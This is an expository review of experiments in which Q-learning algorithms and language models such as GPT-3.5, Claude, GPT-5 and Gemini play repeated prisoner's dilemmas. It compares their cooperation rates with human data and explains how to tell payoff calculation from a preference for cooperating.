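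Spontaneous coupling disappears if the algorithms learn equally fast about both actions. One way to do this is to give each algorithm, after every round, the payoff that the action it didn't take would have earned against the partner's actual choice, and have it update its estimates for both actions. Defecting then has the higher payoff in every update, whatever the partner does, and Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such an algorithm learns to defect. The extra information changes neither the payoffs nor the algorithm's objective, so its earlier cooperation came from a mistaken estimate of what defecting would earn, not from an objective that favoured cooperating.

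## Language models in repeated dilemmas, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to continue a text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. To have one play a repeated dilemma, researchers describe the rules in a written prompt, ask for a choice, report the result and ask again. Unlike a Q-learner, the model doesn't play millions of practice rounds first. It starts with whatever it picked up in training, so it may cooperate from the first round, as many people do. To test whether it also takes account of the payoffs and the chance of another round, researchers have to change those numbers and see whether its choices change.

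### GPT-3.5 in twelve games

In 2023 Kasberger and colleagues had two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, play each other in the twelve games they used for their Q-learners. They ran 250 separate conversations for each combination of δ and R, the reward for mutual cooperation.

In the prompt, the researchers called the two actions A and B, told each copy to maximise its own total payoff, and said that the other player was an AI with the same instructions. Before the first round, each copy had to pass a quiz on its payoffs and on the probability that the game would continue. The researchers asked it to plan ahead, and before every choice they repeated the chance that the game would end. They stopped every game after ten rounds because longer conversations might have been too much for the model, but the prompt described only a random ending.

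*Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the cooperation rates over all ten rounds. The rates for people in the same games are in brackets.

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% (8%) | 81% (21%) | 75% (45%) |
| 0.75 | 76% (19%) | 80% (60%) | 78% (68%) |
| 0.9 | 79% (36%) | 81% (80%) | 82% (89%) |
| 0.95 | 75% (52%) | 81% (83%) | 81% (88%) |

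GPT-3.5's cooperation rate stayed within a range of about seven percentage points, while people's rose from 8% to 89%. In the only game where cooperation is not an equilibrium, at δ = 0.5 and R = 32, GPT-3.5 cooperated more than nine times as often as people. Their rates were close only in the games that most favour cooperation. The introduction to Kasberger and colleagues' 2024 version says the rates are similar at medium values of δ and R, but in the data, and according to a later section of the same paper, they are similar at high values.

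In the appendix's regressions, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.95 increased GPT-3.5's cooperation by about two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold had a statistically significant but tiny effect. Increasing that distance by 0.1 raised cooperation by about half a point. For people in the seventh supergame of the pooled data, the same increase raised cooperation by ten points in games where cooperation is risk dominant.

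These comparisons are not quite fair to the model, because each conversation was a single supergame, while the human averages include people who had played many. Beginners in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, which used the same payoffs, did not respond reliably to δ either. But at δ = 0.5, 34% of them opened with cooperation when R was 32 and 57% when it was 48. GPT-3.5 was more cooperative than these beginners and less responsive to the payoffs, opening with cooperation 89% and 88% of the time in the same two games.

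In the four games most favourable to cooperation, GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more often than beginners. It cooperated 81% to 82% of the time, while people cooperated 66% to 75% of the time in their first supergame and 88% to 99% in their last. GPT-3.5 played only one supergame per conversation, so it could not learn from earlier ones, and such learning produced most of the human response to incentives.

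Kasberger and colleagues also used strategy frequency estimation on the model's choices. GPT-3.5 mostly played Always Cooperate and tit-for-tat, with a good deal of Grim and win-stay-lose-shift. In the 2024 version, they conclude that its failure to respond suggests that language models cannot maximise long-run payoffs when they are unsure what a partner will do. The quiz makes it unlikely that the model simply misread the payoffs, but a model can pass by repeating numbers from the prompt without working out what they imply for a game that may end at any time. The experiment also covers only one model, now more than three years old.

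Other early experiments don't show whether newer models would do better. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had several models, including GPT-4, play many kinds of game against each other, against simple strategies and against people. The models did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and related games, which reward self-interested play, and worse in games that require coordination. But the games were finitely repeated, with no continuation probability, so they provide no evidence on whether GPT-4 responds to one.

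### Six models in Dal Bó's experiment

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six newer models instructions based on Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, keeping its random endings, fixed lengths and the payoffs of its first game. With these payoffs, cooperation is not an equilibrium at δ = 0 or 0.5, but it is risk dominant at δ = 0.75, where the basin of attraction of Always Defect is about 0.31. Few other experiments with language models use values of δ on both sides of the thresholds for equilibrium and risk dominance.

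Each session had 24 players, four copies of each model, who changed partners after every supergame. The table shows cooperation over all rounds, with the human figures Zheng and colleagues use for comparison.

| Player | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9% | 27% | 38% | 10% | 10% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 31% |
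| Claude 3.7 | 63% | 65% | 66% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% | 22% | 38% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Cooperation is an equilibrium at δ = 0.75 but not at δ = 0 or δ = 0.5. No model cooperated noticeably more at 0.75 than at 0.5, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less. Both of these models cooperated more at 0.5 than at 0.

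Comparing the models with the 27% human cooperation rate at δ = 0.5 understates how much more they cooperated than people did. That rate is Dal Bó's average over two sets of payoffs, and the models played only the less favourable one. People cooperated about 17% of the time in that game, less than half the models' average of 38%.

A game with δ = 0 is the same as a game of exactly one round, and people cooperated at nearly the same rate in both, 9% and 10%. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time when the instructions described a random ending with δ = 0, and 38% of the time when they described a fixed ending after one round. Claude 3.7's rates were 63% and 25%. Each model made about 32 choices per treatment, so chance can't explain gaps this large. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about future interaction prompts the models to cooperate even when there are no further rounds. If so,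 some models respond to the mention of a continuation probability but not to its value.

At δ = 0.75, Claude 3.5 cooperated 99% of the time, while the other five models cooperated only about a quarter of the time on average. It therefore hardly punished defection, and almost certainly kept cooperating with partners that kept defecting.

The models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them to reason at length before answering, are at the other extreme. Zheng and colleagues note that both defect almost always in one-shot games, as the theory predicts for self-interested players. But they did the same at δ = 0.75, so their behaviour shows no response to the incentives either. Defecting may still have been profitable in this group, since a player loses nothing by cheating a partner like Claude 3.5 that doesn't retaliate. Reasoning before answering doesn't always lead to defection, since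 Claude 3.7 also reasoned first and cooperated in most rounds of the games with a random ending.

The prompt also told each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, so the models may have been imitating a student's choices instead of making their own.

### Asking for a whole strategy

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked models what they would do after every possible outcome of the previous round, rather than inferring their strategies from play. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, using about 40,000 model calls.

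Pal and colleagues avoid the usual vocabulary of the dilemma in their prompt, which describes an interaction with "another agent" and calls the options L and R. The prompt gives the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and says that the final reward is the total number of points. In the basic version, the interaction lasts "several rounds". They asked five questions, one about the first round and one about the round after each of the four possible outcomes. They asked each question 50 times, in separate calls, and the model had to answer with a single letter.

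The chosen settings make a model's answers fairly predictable, so 50 calls are more like asking one person the same question 50 times than asking 50 people. The calls measure how consistently a model answers this prompt, but not how it would respond to a different description of the same game.

Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so in 41 of 50 calls. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 calls after its partner cheated it, while the others always retaliated. The models differed most in what they did after cheating their partner. Claude went back to cooperating every time, Llama in 49 calls, GPT-5 in 27, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none.

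Pal and colleagues matched these answers to known strategies. They then added a sentence saying that the interaction ends after each round with probability w, which they set at 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The continuation probability δ is 1 − w.

| Model | "Several rounds" | With a stated stopping probability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | Forgiver at every value |
| Llama 3.3 | Generous tit-for-tat | Grim at every value |
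| GPT-4o | Grim | Between Grim and win-stay-lose-shift |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Roughly win-stay-lose-shift | Less cooperation in round 1 and after mutual cooperation as w rises |
| GPT-5 | Between win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver | Less cooperation after cheating its partner and after mutual defection as w rises |

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after its partner defects. Forgiver defects once after its partner defects, then cooperates whatever its partner did in the meantime.

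Claude's and Llama's strategies thus did not depend on the size of the stopping probability. Llama's strategy changed when the prompt first mentioned that the game might end, but it was then the same whether the chance was 1% or 50%. Zheng and colleagues had found something similar with Claude 3.5 and 3.7.

Gemini and GPT-5 both changed in the expected direction. Gemini became less willing to start or continue cooperating. Pal and colleagues report that GPT-5 changed only what it does after a player has defected, so two copies of it could cooperate throughout at every value of w. An experiment that recorded only first-round cooperation, the main measure in studies of people, would have detected the change in Gemini but probably not the one in GPT-5.

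GPT-5's change still makes sense, since any punishment is weaker when fewer rounds are likely to follow. A player who always defects against Forgiver in this game earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. But she gets the 5 first, so she gains by defecting whenever the game might end. At w = 0.01 she expects about 301 points instead of 300, and at w = 0.5 about 7.3 instead of 6. Win-stay-lose-shift has the same weakness, and harsher punishment would remove it.

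Pal and colleagues test whether each strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against itself. When the game never ends, all five basic strategies pass. At w = 0.01, only GPT-4o's and Llama's pass. The test ignores the size of an opponent's gain, so Forgiver fails at w = 0.01 even though that gain is only a third of one percent.

### The stopping probabilities never cross the threshold

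With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equilibrium threshold is 0.5. The four stopping probabilities can be converted as follows.

| Stopping probability w | δ | Basin of Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | about 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the highest stopping probability tested, δ equals the equilibrium threshold, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in every case in the experiment. With these payoffs, Pal and colleagues would have needed a stopping probability w above 0.5 to test a case where it is not.

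Llama's strategy passes the equilibrium test at all four values of w because Llama always plays Grim, and Grim is an equilibrium at each of these values, none of which is above 0.5. At w = 0.6, Grim would fail the test. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that cooperates because cooperation is an equilibrium from one that would cooperate at any stopping probability.

At the first three values of w, a one-in-seven chance of meeting Grim is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. It is reasonable to cooperate at all three, so a model whose behavior doesn't change between w = 0.01 and w = 0.2 has not made a mistake. At w = 0.5, cooperating earns the same as defecting if the player is certain that her partner plays Grim, and less if she has any doubt.

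The comparison between w = 0.2 and w = 0.5 is therefore the most informative. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's two treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people opened with cooperation in only 19% and 26% of supergames, though beginners did so more often. Claude and Llama opened with cooperation as often at w = 0.5 as at 0.01, which is hard to justify by the payoffs unless they could count on their partner to cooperate too.

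### Changing the payoffs

In another set of tests, Pal and colleagues returned to "several rounds" and varied the cost of cooperating, x, over every whole number from 0 to 10. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10, and mutual defection gave each x. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10 + x, and the cooperator got 0. Defecting therefore gained a player x in the current round, whatever the partner did.

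In scaled payoffs, g and ℓ are both x/(10 − x), so the equilibrium threshold is x/10. The prompt gives no continuation probability, so we can't say exactly where cooperation stops being an equilibrium. But at x = 9, cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.9, which means an expected length of at least ten rounds, more than "several" usually suggests. Of the experiment's tests, these come closest to the region where cooperation is not an equilibrium.

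GPT-5 and Gemini, the two models that responded consistently to the stopping probability, also gave up cooperation when its cost was high. GPT-5 used Forgiver at low costs, cooperated less as the cost rose, and came close to Always Defect at the highest costs. Gemini moved from win-stay-lose-shift to a version of Grim that starts with a defection, so two copies would never cooperate with each other.

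Claude used Forgiver at every cost x below 10. Llama kept cooperating in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and changed only how it responded to defection, sometimes becoming more cooperative as the cost rose. GPT-4o switched from win-stay-lose-shift to Grim, a sensible adjustment. A partner who always defects against win-stay-lose-shift or Forgiver earns 10 + x and x in alternate rounds, an average of 5 + x. When x is above 5, this exceeds the 10 from mutual cooperation, so a player needs a longer punishment to deter cheating. This is why Pal and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, the models' strategies stopped being cooperative equilibria above x = 5, and why GPT-4o was the main exception.

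Pal and colleagues had the five models' strategies play each other under 15 sets of conditions, and Claude's came first in 12 despite its inflexibility. But this success depends on the opponents. Most of the strategies began by cooperating, so returning quickly to cooperation after a defection was an advantage. A player who always defected would exploit Forgiver in every second round.

### One sentence can matter more than the odds

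Adding one sentence to the prompt changed several models' play more than any stopping probability did. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to almost complete defection. Llama played Grim, and GPT-5 played a partly random version of win-stay-lose-shift. The basic prompt already defined the reward as the total number of points, so the added sentence hardly changed the stated goal.

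In a game of several rounds, always defecting is often a poor way to maximise points. Against a Grim partner, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while cooperating earns 3 a round and is ahead in total from the third round onwards. The results therefore do not show that these models know defecting pays and usually choose not to do it. The sentence may have led the models to treat the game as a contest rather than to calculate better, since an instruction to think about winning had nearly the same effect on all five. In contrast, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 80% of the time in Kasberger and colleagues' experiment, although its prompt repeatedly told it to maximise its own payoff.

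Sentences that encouraged kindness worked too. Told to "Be a saint", four models always cooperated and Llama played Forgiver.

The strategies also depended on how many past rounds the prompt described. When it gave the results of the last two rounds instead of one, Claude no longer forgave a betrayal after a single round of punishment. It defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had betrayed it in the round before that. Calling Forgiver "Claude's strategy" could therefore mislead, since Claude used it only when the prompt left out the earlier betrayal.

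### Ten rounds with a known end

Pal and colleagues also had the models play whole games against each other, with the history of the game in the prompt. In one treatment, they told the models that the game would last at least ten rounds, and every model cooperated in every round. In the other, they told the models that it would last exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 then cooperated until the last round of every game and defected in that round, while the other four models still cooperated throughout.

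Defecting in round 10 earns more whatever the partner does, so a model whose only goal is points can choose correctly without predicting its partner's move. Embrey and colleagues' experiment showed that experienced people almost always defect in the last round. Pal and colleagues also report that none of the models used backward induction, the reasoning behind the unravelling of cooperation. GPT-5 lost no points by this against partners that cooperate to the end but would retaliate after a defection, because the most profitable plan against them is to defect only in the last round. It could have gained by defecting one round earlier only against another copy of itself.

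### Twenty-five models and scripted opponents

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played 38 games with a known end, most of them for ten rounds. The prompt stated the number of rounds and labelled the options with a pair of neutral letters that changed from one trial to the next.

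Four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. We can measure how much their incentives differ using Embrey and colleagues' version of the basin for games with a known end.

| Affonso's name | T | R | P | S | g | ℓ | Basin, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Canonical | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
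| Harsh | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The "mild" game is the riskiest for a cooperator, who loses twice as much from being cheated as they gain from mutual cooperation. The other three games have nearly the same basins. In the "harsh" game, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn 7 points every two rounds, while two who always cooperate earn 6, so defection may be part of a cooperative arrangement. Affonso's main cooperation rates average these four games with six others, such as contributing to a public good, so they can show how models differ but not how any model responds to the payoffs.

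Affonso reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but part of this gap may come from the opponents they faced. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly smaller models that played each other as well as scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat and Always Defect. Opus 4.6 was one of the nine most advanced models, which played only scripted opponents, with one trial per pairing instead of five. Affonso also takes a 30-point difference between Anthropic's small and large models as a sign that the company's more capable models cooperate more, but this difference may also come partly from the opponents.

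Rates that take account of what the opponent did in the previous round are easier to compare.

| Model | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

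Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated when its opponent had cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano hardly ever did. Differences between opponents are very unlikely to explain a gap of 90 points in this column, so the models themselves behave differently. The table also shows that Opus 4.6 cooperates conditionally, since it retaliated against defection nearly as reliably as the Gemini models did.

Affonso emphasises that cooperation changed sharply between generations of models. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as 33-fold, but that figure compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. The decline also does not hold for all of OpenAI's recent models, since GPT-5.4 cooperated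 48.4% of the time. An estimate of how cooperative OpenAI's or Google's models are would therefore depend heavily on which ones a researcher tested.

Llama 3.3 behaved very differently in two experiments. In Pal and colleagues' basic test, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after a defection, which Affonso describes as a strategy that rewards defection. The experiments differed in their games, option labels, settings and whether the game had a known end, and any of these might explain the difference in behavior. But if such changes can affect its play this much, we can't infer from either result how Llama generally plays.

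### What models do in the last round

Affonso also recorded how cooperation changed over ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than 54% of rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped cooperating in the last round. Both models used the information that the game was about to end, as GPT-5 did in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the older model in that experiment, cooperated to the end.

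Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly 100% of first rounds and 56.9% of last rounds. The approaching end may not have caused this decline, because by round 10 some of its scripted opponents had been defecting for a long time, and it usually retaliated. If about 59% of opponents had cooperated in round 9, its normal responses would produce exactly this rate, so it may have treated the last round like any other. Affonso suggests that cooperation works as a goal in itself for these models, since fairness and mutual benefit appear in their written reasoning even in the last round. He acknowledges that they may instead not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

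We can compare the three patterns by what they would earn in the canonical game against tit-for-tat, one of the scripted opponents.

| Plan for ten rounds | Points against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Cooperate until round 9, then defect | 32 |
| Cooperate in every round | 30 |
| Defect in every round | 14 |

Gemini 3 Pro's typical pattern scores highest against this opponent, and Opus 4.6 scores only 2 points less because it doesn't defect at the end. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round. This is the closest of the three to the equilibrium prediction for a game with a known end, but it scores less than half as much as the others here. Always defecting does better against opponents that ignore what the other player does, and would score the maximum of 50 points against Always Cooperate. But GPT-5 Nano treated cooperating and defecting opponents almost the same, so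 it could not have been choosing the best plan for each.

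## Telling calculation from preference in an AI agent

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most of its rounds and GPT-5 Nano in almost none, but we can't infer why from their cooperation rates. An agent may cooperate because it expects to earn more that way, because it gives weight to its partner's earnings, or because it tends to pick whichever option sounds agreeable. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change the incentives and see whether the agent's choices change.

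If an AI agent, like people, cooperates more as a game crosses the thresholds where cooperation becomes an equilibrium and then risk dominant, its choices track the incentives. If it also cooperates often below the equilibrium threshold, where a player who cares only about her own payoff should usually defect, it may have a preference for cooperating.

Tracking the incentives is a form of strategic competence, but it doesn't prove that the agent calculated anything. People do it mostly by trial and error, and so do Q-learners. A language model could copy the human pattern from published experiments in its training data, so a test should use payoffs that none of those experiments used.

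### Three invented agents

The six treatments of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment show how the inference works. The temptation payoff is 50, the punishment payoff 25 and the sucker's payoff 12. The table gives real first-round cooperation rates for humans and invented ones for agents A, B and C.

| δ | R | Basin of Always Defect | Agent A (invented) | Agent B (invented) | Agent C (invented) | People, first supergame | People, all supergames |
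|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 8% | 88% | 3% | 34% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 22% | 87% | 4% | 34% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 20% | 90% | 2% | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 55% | 91% | 3% | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 70% | 89% | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 90% | 90% | 4% | 57% | 85% |

We can summarise each player with two numbers. The level is the cooperation rate at δ = 0.5 and R = 32, the only treatment in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The slope is how many percentage points cooperation rises when the basin shrinks by 0.1, according to the best-fitting straight line through the six points.

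| Player | Level below the threshold | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8% | 9.5 |
| Agent B | 88% | 0.3 |
| Agent C | 3% | 0.0 |
| People, first supergame | 34% | 1.9 |
| People, all supergames | 10% | 7.9 |

Agents A and C have similar levels, so an experiment with only the least favourable game could not distinguish them. Agents B and C have similar slopes, so the slope alone would not distinguish an agent that always cooperates from one that never does. Kasberger and colleagues report cooperation rates for GPT-3.5 over all rounds of the same six games. These rates give a level of 76% and a slope of 0.2, close to agent B's.

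Random errors raise a low level and flatten the slope. If agent A chose at random 40% of the time, its level would rise from 8% to about 25% and its slope would fall from 9.5 to 5.7, even though its goals had not changed. This matters for language models because the experimenter usually sets how random their answers are.

A model that starts every supergame with no memory of earlier ones is comparable to a human beginner. In the pooled data, beginners cooperated 34% of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium and 51% where it was. By supergame 15, the rates were 17% and 53%. An agent with rates of 35% and 50% would therefore resemble beginners but seem insensitive to incentives compared with experienced people. The prompt would have to include the results of earlier supergames for a fair comparison with experienced people. Even then the match would be imperfect, since the model has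 probably read far more about the prisoner's dilemma than any student in the laboratory.

### Agent C may be playing well

Always Defect is an equilibrium at every δ, so agent C's defection doesn't show that it is the least capable of the three. If its partners always defect, or it has good reason to expect that they will, defecting is its best choice in all six treatments. Agent C may understand the game as well as agent A does but be more pessimistic about its partners.

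We could settle this by telling agent C that its partner is a program that plays Grim. At δ = 0.75 and R = 48, cooperating throughout earns an expected 192 points and defecting throughout earns 125. At δ = 0.5 and R = 32, cooperating earns 64 and defecting earns 75. An agent that wants points and understands the game should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. If agent C defects in both, it has made a mistake or it wants something other than points.

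### Why might agent B cooperate everywhere?

A preference is only one explanation for agent B's behavior. Another is that it misread the game, for example by assuming that an even chance of another round means the game will last many rounds. Comprehension questions can detect some misreadings, though a model may answer them correctly and still not use the answers when it chooses.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can rank the payoffs in a contract they have been assigned, and separately records what they choose. Some models chose the option with the higher private payoff and others did not, although both groups correctly ranked 0.50 above 0.45. They prioritized different consequences. The stated priority of Anthropic's Fable, for instance, was consistently safety. A correct answer to a comprehension question therefore makes it less likely that a model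 misread the contract, but does not show what the model was trying to achieve.

Agent B may instead be repeating what it learned in training about the prisoner's dilemma. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this. One prompt describes the usual game, with prison sentences as payoffs. Another keeps the familiar wording but changes the sentences. A player whose partner cooperates now serves three years for cooperating and five for defecting, and a player who cooperates with a defector goes free. Since no sentence is shorter than going free, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does. A model that defects here because defection is the textbook answer is responding to the familiar wording rather than the payoffs.

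This test would not catch agent B, because cooperating is the right choice in the altered game. A test for remembered cooperation would need payoffs that make the familiar cooperative action worse for both players.

Neutral labels deal with part of the same problem. A model trained to be helpful and polite may favour an action called "cooperate" because of its name, so Pal and colleagues called the actions L and R. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) labels the actions Circle and Square in some of its games and randomly varies which label goes with which action between games, so that a preference for one symbol can't be mistaken for a preference for cooperating. Neutral labels don't hide the structure of the payoffs, however, and a model may recognise the dilemma from the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0.

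Finally, agent B may expect its partner to be a copy of itself. If it is certain that both will make the same choice, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation gives it a higher payoff in every prisoner's dilemma at every δ. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound when neither player can influence the other. But an agent that reasons this way can cooperate without caring about its partner, and experiments in which a model plays itself can encourage this reasoning.

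The agent does not have to be certain. Let c be the probability it gives to its partner making the same choice, whichever choice that is. In a single round, cooperating then earns cR + (1 − c)S and defecting earns cP + (1 − c)T, so cooperating is better if

c ≥ (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

For R = 32, 40 and 48, the agent should cooperate only if c is at least 0.84, 0.72 and 0.62 respectively. The choice of an agent that is only fairly sure of the match should therefore depend on the payoffs, while an agent that is completely sure should cooperate at all three values of R.

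### A preference should respond to payoffs too

Suppose agent B does care about its partner, and values each of the partner's points at α of its own. In a single round with a partner who will cooperate, B gains T − R by defecting and the partner loses R − S. B should cooperate if α is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is the altruism condition from the human experiments written in terms of the original payoffs.

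| R | Gain from defecting | Cost to the partner | α needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 10 | 28 | 0.36 |
| 48 | 2 | 36 | 0.06 |

An agent with an α of 0.5 should defect when R is 32 and cooperate when R is 40 or 48. If it thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the values of α required for cooperation at these three rewards become 0.69, 0.43 and 0.25, which are closer together but in the same order. An agent following a fixed habit would cooperate at the same rate at all three rewards.

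Single-round games are the best place to look for this pattern, because a selfish agent should defect in them at all three rewards. In the repeated game at δ = 0.5 and R = 32, an α of only 0.41 makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a partner who is certain to play Grim, so concern for the partner is hard to separate from concern for the future.

This also limits what we can conclude when a model responds to payoffs. *FAIRGAME* (2025), which tested models in several languages, reports that all of them were on average more selfish than usual when the payoffs were harsh and more cooperative when they were mild. Both selfish and moderately altruistic agents should behave this way in a repeated game.

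An agent that values its partner's points almost as much as its own would cooperate at all three rewards, just like an agent that cooperates out of habit. Telling them apart requires a game in which a defector gains more than its partner loses. In Affonso's "harsh" game, where T is 7, R is 3 and S is 0, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 4 points and its partner loses 3. Even an agent that values both players' points equally should defect there, provided it is sure that its partner will cooperate. An agent that still cooperates with that certainty is not trying to maximize the sum of the points.

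An AI agent whose cooperation does not change with the payoffs may be following a rule, such as never being the first to cheat. Many people would call such a rule a moral preference. The altruism formula can identify concern for a partner's earnings, but a lack of response to payoffs does not rule out other moral motives.

Another test is to change only the sucker's payoff, S, which leaves the equilibrium threshold unchanged. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, lowering S from 12 to −20 increases the basin of Always Defect from 0.27 to 0.56, so a selfish agent with doubts about its partner should cooperate less. But a lower S also makes defecting more harmful to a cooperative partner. In a single round with a partner who is certain to cooperate, the weight α that an agent must put on its partner's payoff to cooperate falls from 0.36 to 0.17, so an altruistic agent should become more willing to cooperate.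 An experimenter can therefore separate fear of being cheated from reluctance to cheat by varying how much the agent knows about its partner.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the required α, g and ℓ unchanged, so it should not affect cooperation, and among people it seems not to. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tests five models at ten scales and in five languages, and reports that scale did affect cooperation. An agent whose cooperation depends on whether the prompt says 3 points or 300 is responding to something other than incentives or concern for its partner. The same paper criticises researchers who characterise a model by its cooperation rate under a single set of payoffs. The invented agents show why, since A and B both cooperate 90% of the time at δ = 0.75 and R = 48.

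### Partners whose choices are known

If the agent knows what its partner will do, the rival explanations make different predictions. In the table below, the game lasts one round, and the agent knows that its partner's choice is fixed in advance.

| Why the agent usually cooperates | Partner certain to cooperate | Partner certain to defect |
|---|---|---|
| It values its partner's earnings | Cooperates more as R rises from 32 to 48 | Cooperates only if α is at least 0.52, whatever R is |
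| It has a fixed habit | Cooperates equally at every R | Still cooperates |
| It expects its partner to match its choice | Defects | Defects |
| It overestimates the chance of another round | Defects | Defects |

The value 0.52 is 13/25, because an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 13 points and its partner gains 25. Neither number depends on R.

A scripted partner has no use for points, which is why Duffy and colleagues used a computer opponent to remove altruism from their experiment. A researcher testing for altruism with a scripted partner has to tell the agent who benefits. For example, the researcher could tell the agent in one version that a person receives the program's earnings and in another that nobody does. More cooperation in the first version would be better evidence of concern for others than a high rate of cooperation in either version alone.

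In a repeated game, Grim is a better choice than tit-for-tat for a partner whose strategy the player knows. With Duffy and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating against tit-for-tat is the best choice only when δ is at least 0.75, so the games would have to be long. Also, a player who returns to cooperation after defecting has certainly made a mistake against Grim, but not necessarily against tit-for-tat.

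When the partner's strategy is unknown, the experimenter can ask the agent what it expects. At δ = 0.5 and R = 40, a selfish agent should cooperate only if it gives Grim a probability of at least 0.72. If it says 50% and cooperates, it gives up an expected 4 points, which the experimenter needs to explain. If it says 90%, its cooperation may be entirely selfish. Asking the question may influence the choice, so the experimenter should leave it out of some trials.

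### Separating ability from willingness

Experimenters need to test the agent with two prompts. One states no objective, so the agent has to decide what to aim for. The other tells it to maximise its own points, which tests whether it can find the choice that does so. If an agent always cooperates under the first prompt but chooses correctly on both sides of the threshold under the second, it can work out how to maximise its points but does not ordinarily aim to.

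When Pal and colleagues told five models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to Always Defect, so their usual cooperation did not come from an inability to identify the exploitative action. But the experiment did not test whether the models could judge when defection would give them a higher payoff.

Duffy and colleagues separated calculation from preference in people. They chose the continuation probabilities so that always cooperating and always defecting would earn the same on average. They then sorted each supergame by pattern of play and applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying traits behind many correlated measures. A general bias towards cooperation explained 69% of the variation between subjects and a tendency to choose correctly explained 28%, so people differed more in how much they cooperated than in how well they judged when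 to do it. Some of this structure is built into the measures, because a subject who shows one pattern more often must show the others less. A similar analysis of many models or prompts would be easy to run.

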